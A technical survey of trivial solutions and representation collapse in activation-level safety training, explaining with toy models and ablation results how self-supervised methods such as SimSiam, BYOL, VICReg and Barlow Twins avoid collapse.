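# Trivial Solutions and Collapse in Representation-Level Safety Training

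## What a trivial solution is

Representation-level safety training changes a language model's behaviour by setting a target for the numbers the model computes internally, whereas most other safety training sets a target for the text it outputs. Like nearly all neural network training, both reduce a loss, which is a single number computed on a batch of examples and designed to be low when the network does the right thing. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights in small steps that lower the loss, but nothing in the procedure checks why the loss fell. A trivial solution is a setting of the weights that makes the loss low without achieving what its designer intended.

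Researchers in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from data without human labels, have worked for years to prevent trivial solutions, mostly in image encoders. They usually call the result collapse. Much of the vocabulary below comes from their work, though it needs some adapting for language models.

### Losses on activations

A transformer, the architecture of current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the token's representation, or activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.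 The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

In the usual design a layer normalises the stream before using it, so one step of the computation is

h′ = h + F(Norm(h)),

where F is whatever the layer computes. A common choice is RMSNorm, Norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖, with d the number of dimensions and ‖h‖ the length of the vector. If every entry of h triples, the length triples too, and the factor cancels. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives the same invariance for LayerNorm, the older variant. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, draw the practical conclusion: the next block's computation depends on the direction of the stream far more than on its length, so extra length is close to free.

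It is not entirely free. Because F receives an input of fixed size, its output has a bounded size as well, and adding it to a stream that is a hundred times too long barely turns the stream at all. Moderate inflation changes little, then, while extreme inflation mutes the later layers. (Those layers may not have much to lose. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that contributions relative to the stream drop sharply near the middle of the network and recover only in the last few layers.)

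A loss on activations compares activation vectors, for example by the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts or the cosine of the angle between them. Often one of the vectors is a frozen reference, meaning the original model's activations on the same input.

### One weight

The smallest case already shows the problem. To train an image encoder without labels, researchers commonly make two distorted copies of one image, called views, and train the encoder to give both a similar representation. The loss that punishes the difference is an invariance penalty. Now let a single number x stand in for the image and x + d for its distorted copy, and let the encoder have one weight, f(x) = wx. The invariance loss is

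(w(x + d) − wx)² = w²d²,

which vanishes at w = 0, where every input receives the representation 0.

Gradient descent moves w towards zero. The derivative with respect to w is 2wd², so a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − 2ηd², and for small η the weight decays geometrically. Suppose w starts at 1 and d = 0.1. The loss is 0.01, and the representations of the inputs 2 and 5 are 3 apart. By the time w has fallen to 0.01, the loss is ten thousand times smaller and the two representations are only 0.03 apart. The loss does not depend on the input x, so training on it cannot protect the difference between 2 and 5.

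Larger networks have the same kind of trivial solution. *SVMax* (2021) notes that a contrastive loss, which pulls related inputs together and pushes unrelated ones apart, has the trivial solution N(x) = 0 for all x without the term that pushes inputs apart. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) gives the general form h(x) = c, where c is any constant vector.

Holding the output at a fixed length does not prevent collapse, though the toy example might suggest that it would. In that example, dividing the output by w recovers x exactly for any w other than zero, so the information is lost only when w reaches zero. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained an image encoder with a loss that depends only on the angle between vectors. Without their safeguard, the outputs still collapsed onto a single direction.

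### Five forms

The case w = 0 is complete collapse: every input receives the same representation.

In dimensional collapse, the representations still differ, but they vary along only a few of the available directions. Suppose the toy encoder has two inputs and two weights, f(x₁, x₂) = (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), and only x₂ is distorted, by d. The loss is w₂²d², so training drives w₂ to zero and leaves w₁ alone, and every representation ends up on one line in the plane. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) proved a matrix version of this for a one-layer linear encoder in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. Even with a term that pushes unrelated inputs apart, the weights lose the directions in which the distortion varies more than the data do. In practice, Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022) found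 about 30 directions with no variation in an image encoder's 128-dimensional embeddings. Dimensional collapse is less clearly a problem than complete collapse. *iQRL* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning, points out that encoders are often trained specifically to produce a lower-dimensional summary of the input.

Norm growth lowers a loss by lengthening activation vectors instead of changing what they encode. Suppose the loss is −h·v, which falls as the activation h lines up with a chosen direction v. Once h has a positive component along v, doubling h doubles h·v, but after normalisation the next layer receives exactly the same input as before. The loss has no lower bound, so the optimiser can keep reducing it this way indefinitely. McClendon and colleagues found that gradients at the normalisation step shrink in proportion as the vector grows, so corrections from later layers have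 a weaker effect on an inflated activation.

A vacuous loss is already at or near its minimum before training begins, so it gives no useful gradient. One example is the penalty in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a method for preventing the broad misbehaviour that narrow fine-tuning can cause. The penalty is ReLU(z − z₀)² for internal features associated with misalignment, where z is the feature's current activation, z₀ is its activation in the frozen original model, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two models are identical when fine-tuning starts, so the penalty and its gradient are both exactly zero, and training on the penalty alone would leave the model unchanged. *BLOCK-EM* does this deliberately, because a separate fine-tuning loss changes the model and the penalty is needed only when those changes raise a feature's activation above its original value.

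An objective is underdetermined when unintended solutions satisfy it as well as the intended one does. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, give an example from safety training on outputs. They wanted a model to behave equally well whether a request arrives as a multiple-choice question, which a program can grade, or as an open-ended jailbreak, which only a fallible judge can grade. The natural approach is to minimize the average risk plus a penalty, λ times the variance of R₁ and R₂, where R₁ is the risk on the easy multiple-choice format and R₂ is the risk on the hard open-ended one. The penalty vanishes if performance on the hard format improves to match the easy one, but also if performance on the easy format worsens to match the hard one.

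With two formats, the derivative of the full loss with respect to R₁ is ½(1 − λ(R₂ − R₁)). If the two risks could move independently, making the easy case worse would therefore lower the loss only when λ(R₂ − R₁) exceeds one. Wang and colleagues remove this incentive with a stop-gradient, which treats the easy format's score as a constant so that the penalty can change only the other format's score.

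The five terms overlap. Complete collapse, dimensional collapse and norm growth describe what has happened to the vectors, while "vacuous" and "underdetermined" describe the loss. The invariance penalty in the one-weight example is underdetermined, and training on it leads to complete collapse.

### Failures that look similar

Training that reaches a trivial solution has succeeded at optimisation, unlike training that fails to converge. Several variants of Chen and He's encoder failed, but only some of them had collapsed. When they removed the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its lowest possible value, −1, the outputs stopped varying, and accuracy on the thousand-class ImageNet task was 0.1%, which is chance. When they instead froze one small component at its random starting values, accuracy was nearly as bad, at 1.5%, but the loss stayed high and training never converged. Chen and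 He add in a footnote that chance-level accuracy alone cannot establish collapse, since a diverging run may show it too.

Ordinary loss of capability also differs from a trivial solution, because the training may do just what its designers intended and still weaken the model's other abilities. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares versions of the Mistral 7B model. A version trained against adversarial attacks complied with 31.7% of harmful requests on average across attack types, against 76.7% for the standard version, but it scored 6.00 instead of 7.60 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench. The comparison is loose because the two versions' fine-tuning also differed in other ways. Catastrophic forgetting is another ordinary loss of capability. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes it as training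 on new tasks overwriting what a network had learned for old ones. That paper is mainly about model collapse, the decay of generative models trained repeatedly on their own output, which shares only a name with the collapse discussed here.

Neural collapse is easy to confuse with complete collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three image-classifier architectures on seven datasets, continuing long after the training error reached zero. The last-layer activations of each class converged until they nearly matched the class average, while the class averages moved as far apart as they could. The total covariance of the activations is the sum of a between-class part and a within-class part. Only the within-class part goes to zero in neural collapse, whereas both parts go to zero in complete collapse.

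For C classes, the averages, measured from their common centre, end up with equal lengths and equal angles between them, with cosine −1/(C − 1). Three classes, for example, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Since the centred averages sum to zero, they span C − 1 dimensions, so a ten-class classifier with a 512-dimensional last layer ends up using nine directions. This is a severe dimensional collapse by the definition above, but Papyan and colleagues found that generalisation and robustness to adversarial inputs improved while it happened. We can't tell a damaged representation from a well-organised one by counting directions unless we also know which distinctions the network needs.

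Whether collapse is harmless therefore depends on what the network is used for. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) found that, across the layers of one image network, stronger neural collapse went with better detection of unfamiliar inputs (correlation 0.77) and worse transfer to new categories (−0.60). Language models may not show neural collapse at all. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists noise-free labels and training past zero error among the conditions for it, and ordinary text, where many next words are possible, fits neither very well.

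### Why the loss curve does not help

In all five forms, a low loss is part of the failure. A collapsed encoder has the lowest possible invariance loss. Norm growth makes the loss fall steadily. A vacuous loss is already at its minimum when training starts, and an underdetermined loss has the same value at the good solution as at the bad one.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, observed loss improving while performance got worse. They trained small networks on two standard image datasets to place each image's vector close to a vector for its label. Both vectors were free to move, so mapping every image and label to the same constant vector would give a loss of exactly zero. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. In a variant with a stop-gradient and a shared linear layer, accuracy stayed high,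 although the loss levelled off above the values reached without the stop-gradient.

The same work shows that a trivial solution can exist without training ever reaching it. In its simplified mathematical model, collapse does not occur if every example can match its label, but a small fraction of examples that cannot match is enough to cause it. Collapse then proceeds slowly, after the fast early improvement. A run that stops early may therefore avoid it entirely, but the loss curve does not show in advance when collapse will begin.

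Detecting any of this takes a separate measurement, which can itself miss some problems. Effective rank, which estimates how many directions the representations use, cannot detect norm growth because it ignores overall rescaling, as *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) notes.

### Training from scratch and altering a trained model

The self-supervised literature mostly concerns encoders that start from random weights. Such an encoder has no distinctions worth preserving yet, and nobody knows in advance what its users will need, so the sensible aim is to spread all inputs apart. In Meta AI's account, the ideal embeddings span the entire space. The exceptions are distinctions the designer removes through the choice of views. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) explains that if one view is a greyscale copy, for example, training pushes the encoder to disregard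 colour.

Safety training starts from a model that already works, and its aims are more selective. Activation consistency training, for example, should erase the difference between a plain request and the same request in a jailbreak wrapper, but preserve the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one. Other methods deliberately scramble the model's representations of dangerous material. Some collapse is the goal of these methods, so a remedy that spreads all representations apart would work against them. The most similar work in the self-supervised literature may be *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), which examines collapse only along the directions that a decision depends on.

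One large advantage of starting from a trained model is that a frozen copy of it can serve as a reference. This helps because, as *From Observations to States* (2026), a paper on forecasting, shows, a constant output cannot be the best match for a target that stays fixed during training but varies from input to input. The argument fails if the target is also being trained, because the target can then drift towards a constant too. Safety methods commonly use the frozen model as a fixed target on a retain set of harmless examples, where the model should not change.

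The protection covers only the inputs whose activations are supposed to match the reference. Zou and colleagues pair their retain set with a set of harmful examples, on which training moves the activations away from the originals. Being far from a target that varies by input is a much weaker requirement than matching it. A model may meet this weaker requirement by producing the same vector for every harmful input.

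## SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam: negative examples and one-sided gradients

For a large image encoder, as in the one-weight example, the invariance penalty is lowest when every input receives the same vector. Researchers in self-supervised learning have dealt with this in two ways. SimCLR includes other images in the loss, which penalizes a constant output. BYOL and SimSiam change how training updates the weights, though a constant output still minimizes their loss. This second approach works well in practice but is much harder to explain.

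### Two views and an encoder

All three methods use a joint-embedding setup. The training program randomly distorts each image twice, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, to produce two views, x₁ and x₂. An encoder, usually the image network ResNet-50, turns each view into a representation of 2,048 numbers. A small network called the projection head then maps the two representations to vectors z₁ and z₂, and the loss is computed from these.

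After training, researchers discard the head and keep the encoder. To test the encoder, they freeze its weights, train a linear classifier on its representations and measure how often the classifier picks the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Chance accuracy is 0.1%. The accuracies below come from this test unless another dataset is named.

### Pushing other images away

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR. A batch of N images gives 2N views. For one pair of views the loss is

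ℓ = −log [ exp(cos(z₁, z₂)/T) / Σₖ exp(cos(z₁, zₖ)/T) ],

where the sum runs over every view in the batch except z₁ itself, and T, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in cosine. The 2(N − 1) views of other images are the negative examples. The loss falls when z₁ is close to z₂ and far from the negatives.

A constant output makes every cosine equal to one, so the fraction becomes 1/(2N − 1). For a batch of 64 images, the loss is then log 127, or about 4.84. If instead the two views of each image have the same output and different images have perpendicular outputs, the loss at T = 0.1 is about 0.006. Complete collapse therefore gives a loss far above the minimum. But 64 perpendicular directions fit into half of a 128-dimensional space, so the encoder can reach a low loss on such a batch without using every dimension.

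Training with negatives can still allow trivial solutions other than collapse. Crops of one photograph mostly share their colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart, so they distort colour as well as cropping. They also removed a shortcut through batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations using statistics of the images processed together. Both views of an image are handled by the same processor, so statistics computed separately on each processor can help the network match the views without better representations.

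### Dimensional collapse despite the negatives

Training with negatives can still leave the vectors confined to only some of the available directions. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with 128-dimensional vectors z. They computed the covariance matrix of these vectors over ImageNet's validation images, and then its singular values, each of which gives the variance along one direction. Some of the singular values had fallen to zero.

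They identify two causes. One is strong distortion, the cause they proved for a one-layer encoder. The other, implicit regularisation, needs only a network with more than one layer. In a two-layer linear network, training lines up the two weight matrices, so that each direction passes through one strength a in the first layer and one strength b in the second. The strengths grow as

da/dt = c·a·b² and db/dt = c·b·a²,

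where c measures how much more the images vary than the distortions along that direction. Growth depends steeply on the starting size. Take c = 1 and hold it fixed, with one direction starting at a = b = 0.1 and a weaker one at a = b = 0.05. By the time the stronger direction has reached 1, the weaker one has only reached 0.058. The ratio between their overall gains, a·b, has gone from 4 to about 300. Nothing has pushed the weaker direction towards zero, but its share of the variance is now negligible.

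The projection head affects where the collapse happens. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a head, the encoder's representations collapsed along some directions and accuracy was 51.5%. A linear head raised it to 61.1% and a two-layer nonlinear head to 66.5%. They also reached 62.7% without a head by applying the loss to only a fixed part of the representation. Their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear head protects the encoder. A safety method that applies its loss directly to a language model's residual stream has no such head to discard after training.

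### A slowly averaged target

SimCLR needs many negatives for each pair, and its accuracy drops quickly as the batch shrinks. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) removed the negatives in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (BYOL). The method grew out of a surprising result. They froze a randomly initialised network, whose representations gave an accuracy of 1.4%, and trained another network to predict its outputs from a different view of the same image. The trained network reached 18.8%. A frozen target prevents collapse, but a random one provides little useful information to learn, so BYOL lets the target improve slowly. In safety training, by contrast, the frozen references come from capable models.

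The online network, with weights θ, consists of an encoder, a head and an extra small network q called the predictor. The target network, with weights ξ, has the same encoder and head but no predictor. The online network processes one view and outputs q(z₁), while the target network processes the other and outputs z₂′. The loss is the squared distance between the two outputs after scaling both to length one:

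L = 2 − 2 cos(q(z₁), z₂′),

plus the same term with the views swapped. The optimiser changes only θ. After each step the target moves a little towards the online network,

ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ,

with m starting at 0.996 and rising to 1 over the course of training.

A constant output would still bring this loss to zero. Grill and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why training does not reach this solution. A perfect predictor outputs the average target given z₁, so the remaining error is the variation in the target that z₁ cannot explain. Discarding information from z₁ can only increase that error. Making the target less varied would reduce it, but no gradient acts on the target. They also conjecture that BYOL's two updates together are not gradient descent on any single loss. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) likewise treats the averaged target and the stop-gradient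 as alternatives to ordinary minimisation.

BYOL also seems less prone to the colour shortcut. When crops were the only distortion, BYOL lost 13.1 points of accuracy and SimCLR lost 27.6. Grill and colleagues attribute the difference to BYOL's target, because an online network that keeps only colour cannot predict the other information the target encodes.

### Keeping only the predictor and the stop-gradient

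In SimSiam, Chen and He dropped the averaged target as well. Both views pass through the same encoder and head, and the loss is

L = −½ cos(q(z₁), sg(z₂)) − ½ cos(q(z₂), sg(z₁)).

Here sg marks the stop-gradient, which holds the target side constant.

The outputs of SimSiam, an image encoder, collapsed onto one direction when Chen and He removed its safeguard, the stop-gradient. To measure variation, they scaled each output to length one and took the standard deviation of every coordinate across images. Outputs scattered evenly in all directions would give about 1/√d, or 0.022 for SimSiam's d = 2,048 dimensions. With the stop-gradient, the standard deviation stayed near that value and accuracy reached 67.7%. Without it, the standard deviation fell to zero. Both runs used the same predictor and batch normalisation, so neither component prevents collapse by itself.

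The stop-gradient does not prevent collapse by itself either. Without the predictor, the gradients from the two halves of the symmetric loss add up to one that points in the same direction as it would with no stop-gradient, but is half as large. Training then collapses in the usual way, at half the speed.

The table lists the main ablations. Grill and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and Chen and He for 100, so the useful comparisons are within each method.

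| Method | Variant | Accuracy (%) | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | as designed | 72.5 | no |
| BYOL | target never changes | 18.8 | no |
| BYOL | target copies the online network at every step | 0.3 | yes |
| BYOL | same, with a faster-learning predictor | 66.5 | no |
| BYOL | no predictor | 0.2 | yes |
| SimSiam | as designed | 67.7 | no |
| SimSiam | no stop-gradient | 0.1 | yes |
| SimSiam | no predictor | 0.1 | yes |
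| SimSiam | no batch normalisation in head and predictor | 34.6 | no |

### How the predictor changes the dynamics

The one-weight encoder shows why the two parts work only together. Let z = wx, and let the predictor multiply its input by a single number p. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and variance 1, and the distortions add independent noise of variance v to each view. The loss is the average of ½(pwx₁ − wx₂)². With a stop-gradient on wx₂, gradient descent changes the weight at the rate

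dw/dt = w · p(1 − (1 + v)p),

so w grows whenever p lies between 0 and 1/(1 + v). Without the stop-gradient the rate is

dw/dt = −w · [(1 − p)² + v(1 + p²)].

The bracket is positive for every p, so w shrinks towards zero without the stop-gradient. With v = 0.25 and p = 0.5, for example, w shrinks at a rate of 0.56 without the stop-gradient and grows at a rate of 0.19 with it. Setting p = 1 removes the predictor, and w then shrinks at a rate of 0.25 even with the stop-gradient.

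These are the simplest case of equations that Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, derived for linear networks. The predictor learns too:

dp/dt = a · w²(1 − (1 + v)p),

where a is its learning rate relative to the encoder's. It settles at 1/(1 + v), the best guess at one view from a noisy version of the other, and at that point w stops changing as well. The noise that would otherwise shrink the encoder ends up in the predictor instead.

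Several known training recipes follow from this. A fast predictor helps because it can settle before w has shrunk far. But w² changes in proportion to 1/a, so an extremely fast predictor leaves the representation close to where it started. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, makes the collapsed state stable, and above a strength of 1/(4(1 + v)) it leaves no other stable state. A small amount is still useful because it removes the effect of the encoder's random starting point. It raised BYOL's accuracy on the small image dataset STL-10 from 70.6% to 74.5%.

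With many dimensions, the predictor's main directions gradually line up with those of its inputs, and each direction then follows the scalar equations separately. In BYOL runs, Tian and colleagues saw some directions grow while others shrank towards zero, so the asymmetric methods are also subject to dimensional collapse.

Tian and colleagues also used the theory to build DirectPred, a method that computes the predictor from the correlation matrix of its inputs instead of training it. A direction of size s in that matrix gets a strength of roughly √s in the predictor. DirectPred reached 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. This result supports the theory, although they also tuned some settings by experiment.

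The assumptions are restrictive, though. The networks are linear, the data vary equally in all directions, and the predictor is a symmetric matrix. The last assumption excludes the version of SimSiam that works. SimSiam scored 0.1% with a symmetric linear predictor and 68.1% with an ordinary linear predictor. *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021) extends the analysis to a family of computed predictors, but only expects some of the insights to carry over to BYOL and SimSiam.

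### Examples that cannot all fit

In the linear model, distortion noise shrinks the encoder. In the simplified model of Yao and colleagues, the cause is instead the few examples that cannot match their labels. The model has no network. Every example and every class label is a free vector, and training pulls each example and its label together. A fraction r of the examples is tied to all the labels at once, standing in for mislabelled or ambiguous data. When everything has stopped moving, each label vector yᵢ must satisfy

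yᵢ = (1 − r)yᵢ + rȳ,

where ȳ is the average label vector. For any r above zero this forces all the labels to coincide. Collapse proceeds at about r times the speed of ordinary fitting, so with 5% inconsistent examples it is about twenty times slower.

With a linear predictor W added, shared by examples and labels, and a stop-gradient on whichever side serves as the target, a label's deviation from the average, δ, must satisfy W²δ = (1 − r)δ. Labels can stay apart as long as W multiplies the differences between them by √(1 − r), or about 0.975 for r = 0.05. As in the scalar model, this shrinking happens in the predictor instead of the representations. Without the stop-gradient, labels could stay apart only if a certain matrix had an eigenvalue with absolute value greater than one, and Yao and colleagues prove that it has none.

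In their simulations, most eigenvalues of W² ended near 1 or 1 − r, as predicted, but some ended near zero, a case the analysis had excluded. The proof shows that uncollapsed resting points exist, but not that training will reach one, and collapsed resting points also exist. Yao and colleagues caution that a run with the stop-gradient may still occasionally collapse, especially if it is very long.

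### Drive against decay

*Drive vs. Decay* concerns the start of training, when the weights are small and the question is whether they will grow at all. It studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of one part of an input from another part and usually rely on an averaged target, as BYOL does. Each direction has a drive, which comes from what the visible part reveals about the target, and a decay, which comes from the size of the predictor and the variance of the visible part. Their ratio is μ. Near zero, the weights along a direction change as exp(λt), where

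λ² + (β + k)λ + βk(1 − μ) = 0,

k is the decay and β is the speed at which the averaged target follows the encoder. If μ is above 1, the last term is negative and one solution for λ is positive, so the direction grows. If μ is below 1, it dies out. In the scalar example the drive is p and the decay is (1 + v)p², so μ > 1 is exactly the condition p < 1/(1 + v) again.

Drive grows with the predictor's size and decay grows with its square, so large initial predictor weights are dangerous. Experiments with more than 800 configurations on tabular data support this. Among models that saw most of each input, going from a small to a large initial predictor lowered normalised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.59. The number of directions predicted to grow also correlated with the effective rank of the trained representations, at about 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on a third.

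The evidence on images is more indirect. A transformer predictor initialized close to the identity, so that it passes its input through almost unchanged, improved accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image dataset from 64.6% to 68.6%. But freezing that predictor at its initial values collapsed the representation, so initialization can't be the whole explanation. The proof covers only linear networks near the collapsed state.

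### What remains disputed

The ablations leave little doubt that SimSiam needs both its predictor and its stop-gradient. Researchers still disagree about why this combination works, and *A theoretical framework for self-supervised contrastive learning for continuous dependent data* (2025) calls it unclear how methods without negatives avoid complete collapse.

One disagreement is about the averaged target. Tian and colleagues describe it as an automatic curriculum that gives the predictor a low goal at first and raises it gradually, which keeps the predictor aligned with its inputs. On STL-10, BYOL with a symmetric linear predictor scored 75.1% with averaging and 36.6% without it. In the equation from *Drive vs. Decay*, however, β multiplies the last term without changing its sign, so averaging affects only how fast a direction grows or decays. The two analyses may not conflict, because Tian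 and colleagues let the predictor learn and assume that the target stays proportional to the encoder, whereas *Drive vs. Decay* takes the predictor as given and lets the target move freely. A benefit that works through the predictor's learning would not appear in the second analysis.

It is also unclear how good the predictor needs to be. Grill and colleagues' hypothesis assumes a nearly optimal predictor. In support, they found that BYOL without an averaged target reached 52.5% when they recomputed the best linear predictor for each batch. Tian and colleagues tried an optimal linear predictor on STL-10 and got about 40%, compared with 74–75% for one trained by gradient descent. An optimal predictor may therefore be enough to prevent complete collapse but not to produce good representations.

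Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between fitting the encoder to a stored vector for each image and updating the stored vectors, much like k-means clustering. On this view, the predictor approximates averaging over many distortions of each image. Consistent with this, a version with a running average for each image and no predictor reached 55.0%. But they say the hypothesis does not explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) splits each output vector into the mean shared by all images and a remainder, and finds that the predictor adds a gradient that pushes against the shared mean.

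*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) argues that collapse is unstable because the mismatch between the two sides leaves a nonzero gradient even arbitrarily close to collapse. This nonzero gradient is an assumption of the paper's theorem, justified by the claim that a trained predictor almost never equals the identity exactly. In the linear model of *Drive vs. Decay*, however, the gradient vanishes at collapse for any predictor, and whether training escapes depends on μ.

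## VICReg, Barlow Twins and LeJEPA: penalties on the spread of representations

Unlike BYOL and SimSiam, VICReg, Barlow Twins and LeJEPA address collapse in the loss itself. They penalize outputs that vary too little across a batch, so a constant output is no longer the best solution. None of them needs negative examples, a predictor or a stop-gradient.

The reason a penalty on spread should work is fairly clear, and the penalty is easy to add to another loss, including a safety loss on a language model's activations. But several papers from 2026 found poor representations despite such a penalty. It guards against collapse only in the layer it acts on, for the examples in the batch, and in the statistics it measures.

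This section uses the same joint-embedding setup as before. Below, "representations" are the outputs of the encoder, and "embeddings" are the outputs of the projection head, where the loss applies.

### VICReg's three terms

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, wrote a separate term for each requirement. For a batch of n images with d-dimensional embeddings Z for the first views and Z′ for the second, the loss is

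ℓ = λ·s(Z, Z′) + μ·[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν·[c(Z) + c(Z′)].

The invariance term s is the average squared distance between the two embeddings of an image:

s(Z, Z′) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖².

The variance term v is a hinge on the standard deviation of each coordinate across the batch:

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + ε)),

where zʲ holds the n values of coordinate j and ε is 0.0001. A coordinate costs nothing once its standard deviation reaches 1. If all embeddings coincide, v is 0.99, so this term rules out complete collapse.

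A hinge on the variance itself would push values apart most weakly when collapse is closest, because the derivative of the variance with respect to one value x is proportional to x minus the mean, which vanishes as the values draw together. Taking the square root divides this derivative by the standard deviation, which keeps the push at about the same strength until the standard deviation falls to around 0.01. Below that, ε dominates the denominator and the push weakens.

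The covariance term c penalizes coordinates that vary together:

C(Z) = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ and c(Z) = (1/d) Σ C(Z)ᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j,

where z̄ is the average embedding. This term rules out redundant coordinates. Researchers have since borrowed the three-part design for probes that look for what a language model treats as true.

### Four points on a line

Suppose four images have the embeddings (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two views of each image agree exactly. The invariance term is zero. Each coordinate has variance 4/3, dividing by n − 1, so its standard deviation is 1.15 and the variance term is zero too. Yet all the points lie on one line, and the second coordinate only repeats the first. Every entry of the covariance matrix is 4/3, which gives

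c = ½ · [(4/3)² + (4/3)²] = 16/9, or about 1.78.

Only the covariance term penalizes this problem. Moving the last two points to (1, −1) and (−1, 1) reduces that term to zero and leaves both variances unchanged.

Shrinking all four points to the origin would also bring c to zero, but v would be 0.99. With equal weights on the two terms, complete collapse therefore has a lower total penalty than the line. With the weights that Bardes and colleagues chose, λ = μ = 25 and ν = 1, the total penalty is 24.75 for collapse and 1.78 for the line.

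The variance term also penalizes some collapsed batches that the covariance term does not. If we rotate the line by 45 degrees, the points become (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0). The covariance is now zero, but the second coordinate has no variance, so v is about 0.5. When both terms are zero, the batch cannot lie on a line or in any other lower-dimensional subspace.

Representations that satisfy VICReg's variance and covariance penalties can still lie on a curve. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius √2 have variance 1 in each coordinate and zero covariance, although a single number, the angle, determines both coordinates. Bardes and colleagues try to reduce this kind of dependence among the encoder's 2,048 outputs by passing them through a nonlinear head with 8,192 outputs and applying the penalties there.

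### Barlow Twins

VICReg took its covariance term from a slightly older method. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, computed the correlation Cᵢⱼ, across the batch, between coordinate i of the first views and coordinate j of the second views. Their loss pushes this matrix towards the identity:

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Cᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j, with λ = 0.005.

The diagonal part combines two of VICReg's requirements, because a coordinate can correlate perfectly across views only if it varies between images and agrees between views. In the four-point example every correlation is 1, so the diagonal part is zero and the off-diagonal part is 2λ, or 0.01. The off-diagonal part can be much larger with 8,192 coordinates, because there are then 67 million off-diagonal entries instead of two.

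Bardes and colleagues point out that because correlations do not depend on scale, the embeddings in Barlow Twins can shrink until they are constant to numerical precision. They note that implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator.

The table shows the results when each group removed parts of its loss. The VICReg runs lasted 100 epochs and the Barlow Twins runs lasted 300.

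| Method | Terms in the loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | all three, weights 25, 25 and 1 | 68.6 |
| VICReg | all three, equal weights | collapse |
| VICReg | invariance and variance | 57.5 |
| VICReg | invariance and covariance | collapse |
| Barlow Twins | both parts | 71.4 |
| Barlow Twins | diagonal only | 57.3 |
| Barlow Twins | off-diagonal only | 0.1 |

In both methods, decorrelation adds more than ten points but on its own does not prevent complete collapse. After 1,000 epochs, both full methods reached 73.2%, compared with 74.3% for BYOL.

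Bardes and colleagues also added their penalties to SimSiam. SimSiam collapsed when it kept its stop-gradient but had neither its predictor nor batch normalisation. Adding the variance penalty to this version raised its accuracy to 56.8%, and adding both penalties raised it to 66.1%. An explicit penalty can therefore prevent collapse without the predictor.

### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

VICReg constrains the variances and covariances of the embeddings, but not the rest of their distribution. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) specifies the whole distribution with a penalty called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), which pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction.

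Comparing distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg compares them along random lines. At each step it draws K random unit vectors a₁, …, a_K and projects the batch onto each one. For each projection it computes the empirical characteristic function, a transform that determines a distribution completely:

φₖ(t) = (1/n) Σⱼ exp(i·t·aₖ·zⱼ),

where i is the imaginary unit. For a standard Gaussian this function is e^(−t²/2), so the penalty is

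SIGReg = (n/K) Σₖ ∫ w(t) |φₖ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt,

with w(t) a weight that keeps the integral finite. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution whose projections onto every line are standard Gaussian must itself be the target Gaussian.

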